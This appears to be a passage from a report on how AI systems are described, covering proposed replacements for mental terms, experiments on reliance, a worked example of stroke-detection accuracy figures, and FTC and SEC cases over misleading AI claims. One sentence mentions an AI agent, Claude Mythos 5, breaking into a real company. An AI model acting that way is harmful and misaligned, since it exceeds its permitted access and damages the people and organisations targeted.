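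Courts must also consider how the manufacturer presents a product. A vendor that advertises that its robot "learns from its mistakes" may lead buyers to expect that it won't repeat a dangerous error. If the robot's weights are fixed and it injures two people in the same way, the second person's lawyer could use the advertisement as evidence of the safety that people were entitled to expect.

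## Rewriting descriptions of AI

Courts usually examine a misleading description only after someone has relied on it and suffered a loss. Critics of mental terms want to change the description before that happens by replacing the mental terms, naming the person or company that acts, offering several analogies instead of one, and stating the system's measured performance. Researchers have done little to test these remedies, and some could leave readers worse informed.

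### Replacing the words

In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, the linguist Emily Bender and Nanna Inie, who led the 2024 product-choice experiments, want writers to describe what people use a system for, not what it is capable of (Bender and Inie, 2026). They would say that a model is "good for" transcribing meetings, because "good at" suggests that it has a skill. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, similarly asks people to stop saying that generative AI learns, thinks or decides (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026).

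A 2026 paper by Inie, Peter Zukerman and Bender, *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"*, helps writers find such language. It has eight categories, up from four in the 2024 study. The new ones are supposed products of thought ("skills"), emotions, human roles ("tutor"), and names and pronouns. Glessmer (2026) lists some of the paper's suggested replacements in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*.

| Usual wording | Proposed wording | Effect on what the reader knows |
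|---|---|---|
| "Image recognition" | "Image labeling" | No longer suggests that the system knows what it sees, but gives no error rate |
| "The model shows bias" | "The model reflects bias" | Hints that the cause lies in the data |
| "ChatGPT assisted students" | "The students used ChatGPT" | Makes clear who was acting |
| "The model consumes data" | "Data is used in setting model weights" | Describes training better, but mentions nobody who did it |

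The last replacement removes a biological word but leaves out the company that collected the data and ran the training. Bender and Inie object to this kind of omission, but they also write that chatbots produce text that "actually no one is accountable for". A company can be held accountable for such text, as Air Canada was when it had to pay for what its chatbot told Jake Moffatt.

Rewording descriptions of AI seems to do little to change readers' opinions, since Inie and colleagues and Hou and colleagues both found near-zero effects. A whole explanation might do more. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, tested this on 604 Americans and, unusually, measured how much people relied on a model's answers. Participants watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or none. One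 video explained how language models generate text, another explained which tasks they suit, and the third presented them as potential companions. Participants also answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading answers from an invented system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves.

People agreed with Theta between 74% and 77% of the time, with no significant difference between the video groups. But those who saw the video about the mechanism agreed with self-contradictory answers only 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that describing models as machines may keep users alert.

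The result is modest and doesn't show that anyone made better decisions. Theta's self-contradictory answers were right as often as its consistent ones, so rejecting more of the contradictory answers wouldn't in itself make people more accurate. The videos differed in what they explained as well as in their wording. If anything, the experiment supports teaching people how a model works, which takes longer than removing words like "understands" from descriptions of it.

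In an earlier run of the experiment, with 470 people, those who had watched the companion video credited models with more mental capacities, but they trusted the output less than people who had watched the video presenting models as tools (4.31 versus 4.77 on a seven-point scale). People who had watched the video about the mechanism felt more positive about models than people who had watched nothing. These results complicate the idea that human-like descriptions increase trust and plain ones reduce it.

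### Naming who acts

Brookings recommends that laws use "decide" only for people and institutions, and use verbs such as "score", "rank" and "classify" for software. It also recommends replacing phrases like "AI verifies identity" with a sentence that names the contractor using the face-matching software, the developer that trained it, and the thresholds that apply.

In the benefits agency's letters, "The AI stopped your payments" might become "The agency stopped your payments because your claim scored 64 and its fraud manager set the limit at 60". A family that receives the second version knows whom to challenge and can ask why the limit is 60.

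Hou and colleagues tested part of this remedy. In their plain articles on recommendation systems, they changed the verbs and also wrote that "companies use" the systems to make predictions and influence what people buy. Participants then read about harms such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility. The plain wording made no clear difference to the rankings. However, the question listed the developer or deployer, which would have reminded any participants who had forgotten that a company was involved. The articles also described companies in general, and the harms involved other systems, so no participant read an account of a failure that named the company responsible.

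Naming who acted can be useful even if it never changes a reader's opinion, because an inspector or a court can use the name. But the writer has to know who acted. In the first days after a failure, an agency may not know whether its vendor changed the model or its own staff changed the threshold. Stating that the cause is unknown is then better than confidently naming the wrong party.

### One product, described three ways

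Suppose a vendor offers a hospital some software that looks for signs of stroke. The product and its figures are invented. The vendor's brochure says:

> The system understands brain scans.

Without the mental term, this might become:

> The software classifies brain scans as showing or not showing signs of stroke.

With test results, it becomes:

> We tested the software on 1,000 brain scans, 50 of which showed a stroke. It flagged 45 of the 50 strokes and missed 5. It also flagged 76 of the 950 scans that showed no stroke.

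The second version is more accurate than the first, and it describes what the output looks like. But it would also fit a program that flipped a coin for each scan. The hospital can judge how reliable the software is only from the third version.

| | Stroke | No stroke | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 76 | 121 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 874 | 879 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The software's sensitivity, the share of strokes that it flags, is 45/50, or 90%. Its specificity, the share of stroke-free scans that it correctly does not flag, is 874/950, or 92%. Of its 121 alerts, 45 are real, or 37%, because scans without a stroke are so much more common that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. A hurried reader could conclude from the sensitivity and specificity that about nine alerts in ten are real, so the vendor should give the counts as well as the percentages.

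The hospital can make this estimate because the description includes the figures. It could still do so if the vendor put the word "understands" back and kept the figures.

Figures also have limits. The test included only 50 strokes, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The share of alerts that are real also depends on who gets scanned. If only 5 in 1,000 of the patients scanned had a stroke, and the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 5% of the alerts would be real. Brookings says that a purchasing specification that asks for a system to "see an apple" is less useful than one that states the image conditions, the performance threshold and the errors the buyer will tolerate.

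The figures alone aren't enough to judge the risk, because the harm from the five missed strokes also depends on what the staff do with scans that the software doesn't flag. If radiologists read every scan, starting with the flagged ones, a miss may only delay a patient's treatment, but if they read only the flagged scans, the patient may die. A sentence such as "Our radiologists read every scan within an hour" is therefore as important as the error rate, and it also makes clear who is responsible for a late reading.

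Inie and colleagues warn that performance figures may not mean much to people who don't know the technology. Chen and colleagues mention earlier studies in which information about a system's accuracy increased people's reliance on it. Greater reliance is appropriate when the system is good, but it is dangerous when the test was easier than the job. A hospital would therefore do well to test diagnostic software on its own old scans before relying on the vendor's numbers.

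### More than one analogy

Most readers won't see a table of test results, and will understand an unfamiliar system by comparing it to something they know. Some researchers would therefore give them several comparisons. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Cheng and Murthy (2026) argue that any single metaphor is partial, so they propose a spectrum of metaphors for language model interfaces. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* discusses "library" and "junior scientist" as analogies that highlight different aspects of the models.

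An official who thinks of a language model as a library will ask what it contains and who chose the contents, but she won't expect it to invent a book. If she thinks of it as a junior scientist, she will expect original ideas, some of them wrong, and have somebody check them, but she may also expect it to remember her corrections. Each analogy helps her notice a risk that the other obscures, which is a good reason to use both. However, she may not take the right part from each. Both sides in the American copyright cases compared a model to a human reader, and each used whatever parts of the comparison helped it.

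Experiments offer little guidance on whether a second metaphor would correct the first. Participants in the crime studies, Khadpe and colleagues' work on chat assistants, and Chen and colleagues' video study each received only one metaphor.

### When plain wording misinforms

Some participants in the 2024 product study took "automatic pattern matching" to mean that a product wasn't AI. An official who made the same mistake might not apply the rules on AI to such a product. A writer can avoid this by calling the product AI once and then describing what it does: "This is an AI product. It sorts emails by comparing them with past ones."

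Length is another problem. Bender and Inie admit that technical descriptions don't mean much to the average user and that their rewordings may feel awkward at first, though they expect repetition to make them normal. In a June 2026 guide to such rewordings, published in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, they suggest calling an AI agent a "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator". Few readers would get through a briefing paper written like that. If they did get used to the phrase, they would probably treat it as a name and stop thinking about what "probabilistic" means, much as they now do with "machine learning".

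The phrase also leaves out the fact about agents that an official most needs to know, that they can pursue a task through many steps without anyone approving each one. Nobody who read it would expect the system to break into a real company, as Claude Mythos 5 did. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests a better term, "agentic tool", for a system that acts with some independence on goals that people have set. This term describes the capability without implying that the system has motives or moral responsibility.

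Technical substitutes can also be too narrow. To avoid the word "learn", a legislator might write a rule for systems that "keep changing their weights" after release. That rule would not cover Tablan and colleagues' banking agent, which improved while its weights stayed fixed. "Learn" covers both kinds of system, and the rule could define the word to exclude its human associations.

Mental terms can suggest experiments to researchers, as "believed" did when Anthropic investigated the hacking incidents. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) accepts that human-like terms are often useful in research, but warns they may also constrain how the technology develops.

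### How rarely anyone tests a remedy

Research on what AI systems write, which is part of the work on anthropomorphic design, is older than research on descriptions of AI but not much better tested. *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 papers on the subject. Eleven proposed changes to a system's output, such as removing "I" or adding a statement that the user is talking to an AI. Only five of the eleven tested whether the change made the output seem less human, and only four of the 20 gave wording specific enough to copy.

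Someone can see a chatbot as mechanical and still follow its bad advice, so a test of a remedy for over-reliance has to measure trust or, better, behavior. The reviewers chose the papers for relevance and influence, so five in eleven isn't an estimate for the whole field, but it does suggest that remedies are often recommended before there is much evidence that they work.

The same researchers asked 350 Americans to mark what seemed human-like in chatbot responses and rewrite it. At least one person saw something human-like in about 80% of the 700 examples. Long answers could seem thoughtful, and some participants thought even "Confidence: 100%" showed a system considering its own chances of being right. A figure a system gives about itself may therefore make it seem more like it has a mind. The stroke figures avoid this problem because they come from people testing the software.

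### False claims and metaphors in existing rules

The Generative AI Profile, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2024, is the closest thing to official American guidance on wording. According to Brookings, it stresses accurate accounts of a system's capabilities, limitations and failures. It also warns against extrapolating capabilities from anecdotal tests, and lists inappropriate anthropomorphising among the risks of generative AI. The profile calls a model's false statements "confabulation", and notes the complaint that "hallucination" makes the system sound human. But "confabulation" is also a clinical term, taken from the study of memory disorders. Companies are not legally required to follow the profile.

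The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising. DoNotPay sold an online legal service that it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer and had not hired any lawyers itself. DoNotPay settled for $193,000. The final order, from February 2025, forbids the company from claiming that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

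Securities regulators have brought similar cases on behalf of investors. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a total of $400,000. Delphia had said that its AI used clients' data to choose investments, which the SEC found was untrue. In January 2025 Presto Automation settled, without paying a penalty, over claims about its system for taking drive-through orders. According to the SEC, Presto had said that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. All of these cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the wording.

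The metaphor "robot lawyer" implied that the service could do a lawyer's work. The FTC objected to that claim because the company had no tests to support it, and didn't need to decide whether software can be a lawyer. Regulators can probably act against a metaphor whenever it implies something they can check, but "understands", "thinks" and "neural" usually don't. American law also tolerates vague praise, known as puffery, on the theory that no reasonable buyer relies on it.

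Claims that use mental terms are especially hard to call false because many of these terms have a technical meaning as well as an everyday one. Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) quotes a paper by Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni that calls this "strategic polysemy". A vendor can let buyers take "reasoning" in its everyday sense and, if anyone complains, say that it means the text its model produces before an answer.

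The law gives vendors a reason to prefer vague descriptions. If a company advertises that its stroke software finds 90% of strokes and it finds only 70%, regulators and customers can hold the company to the advertised figure. They have much less basis for a complaint if the company says only that the system "understands brain scans". A hospital can change that incentive by refusing to buy software without accuracy figures and by writing those figures into the contract.
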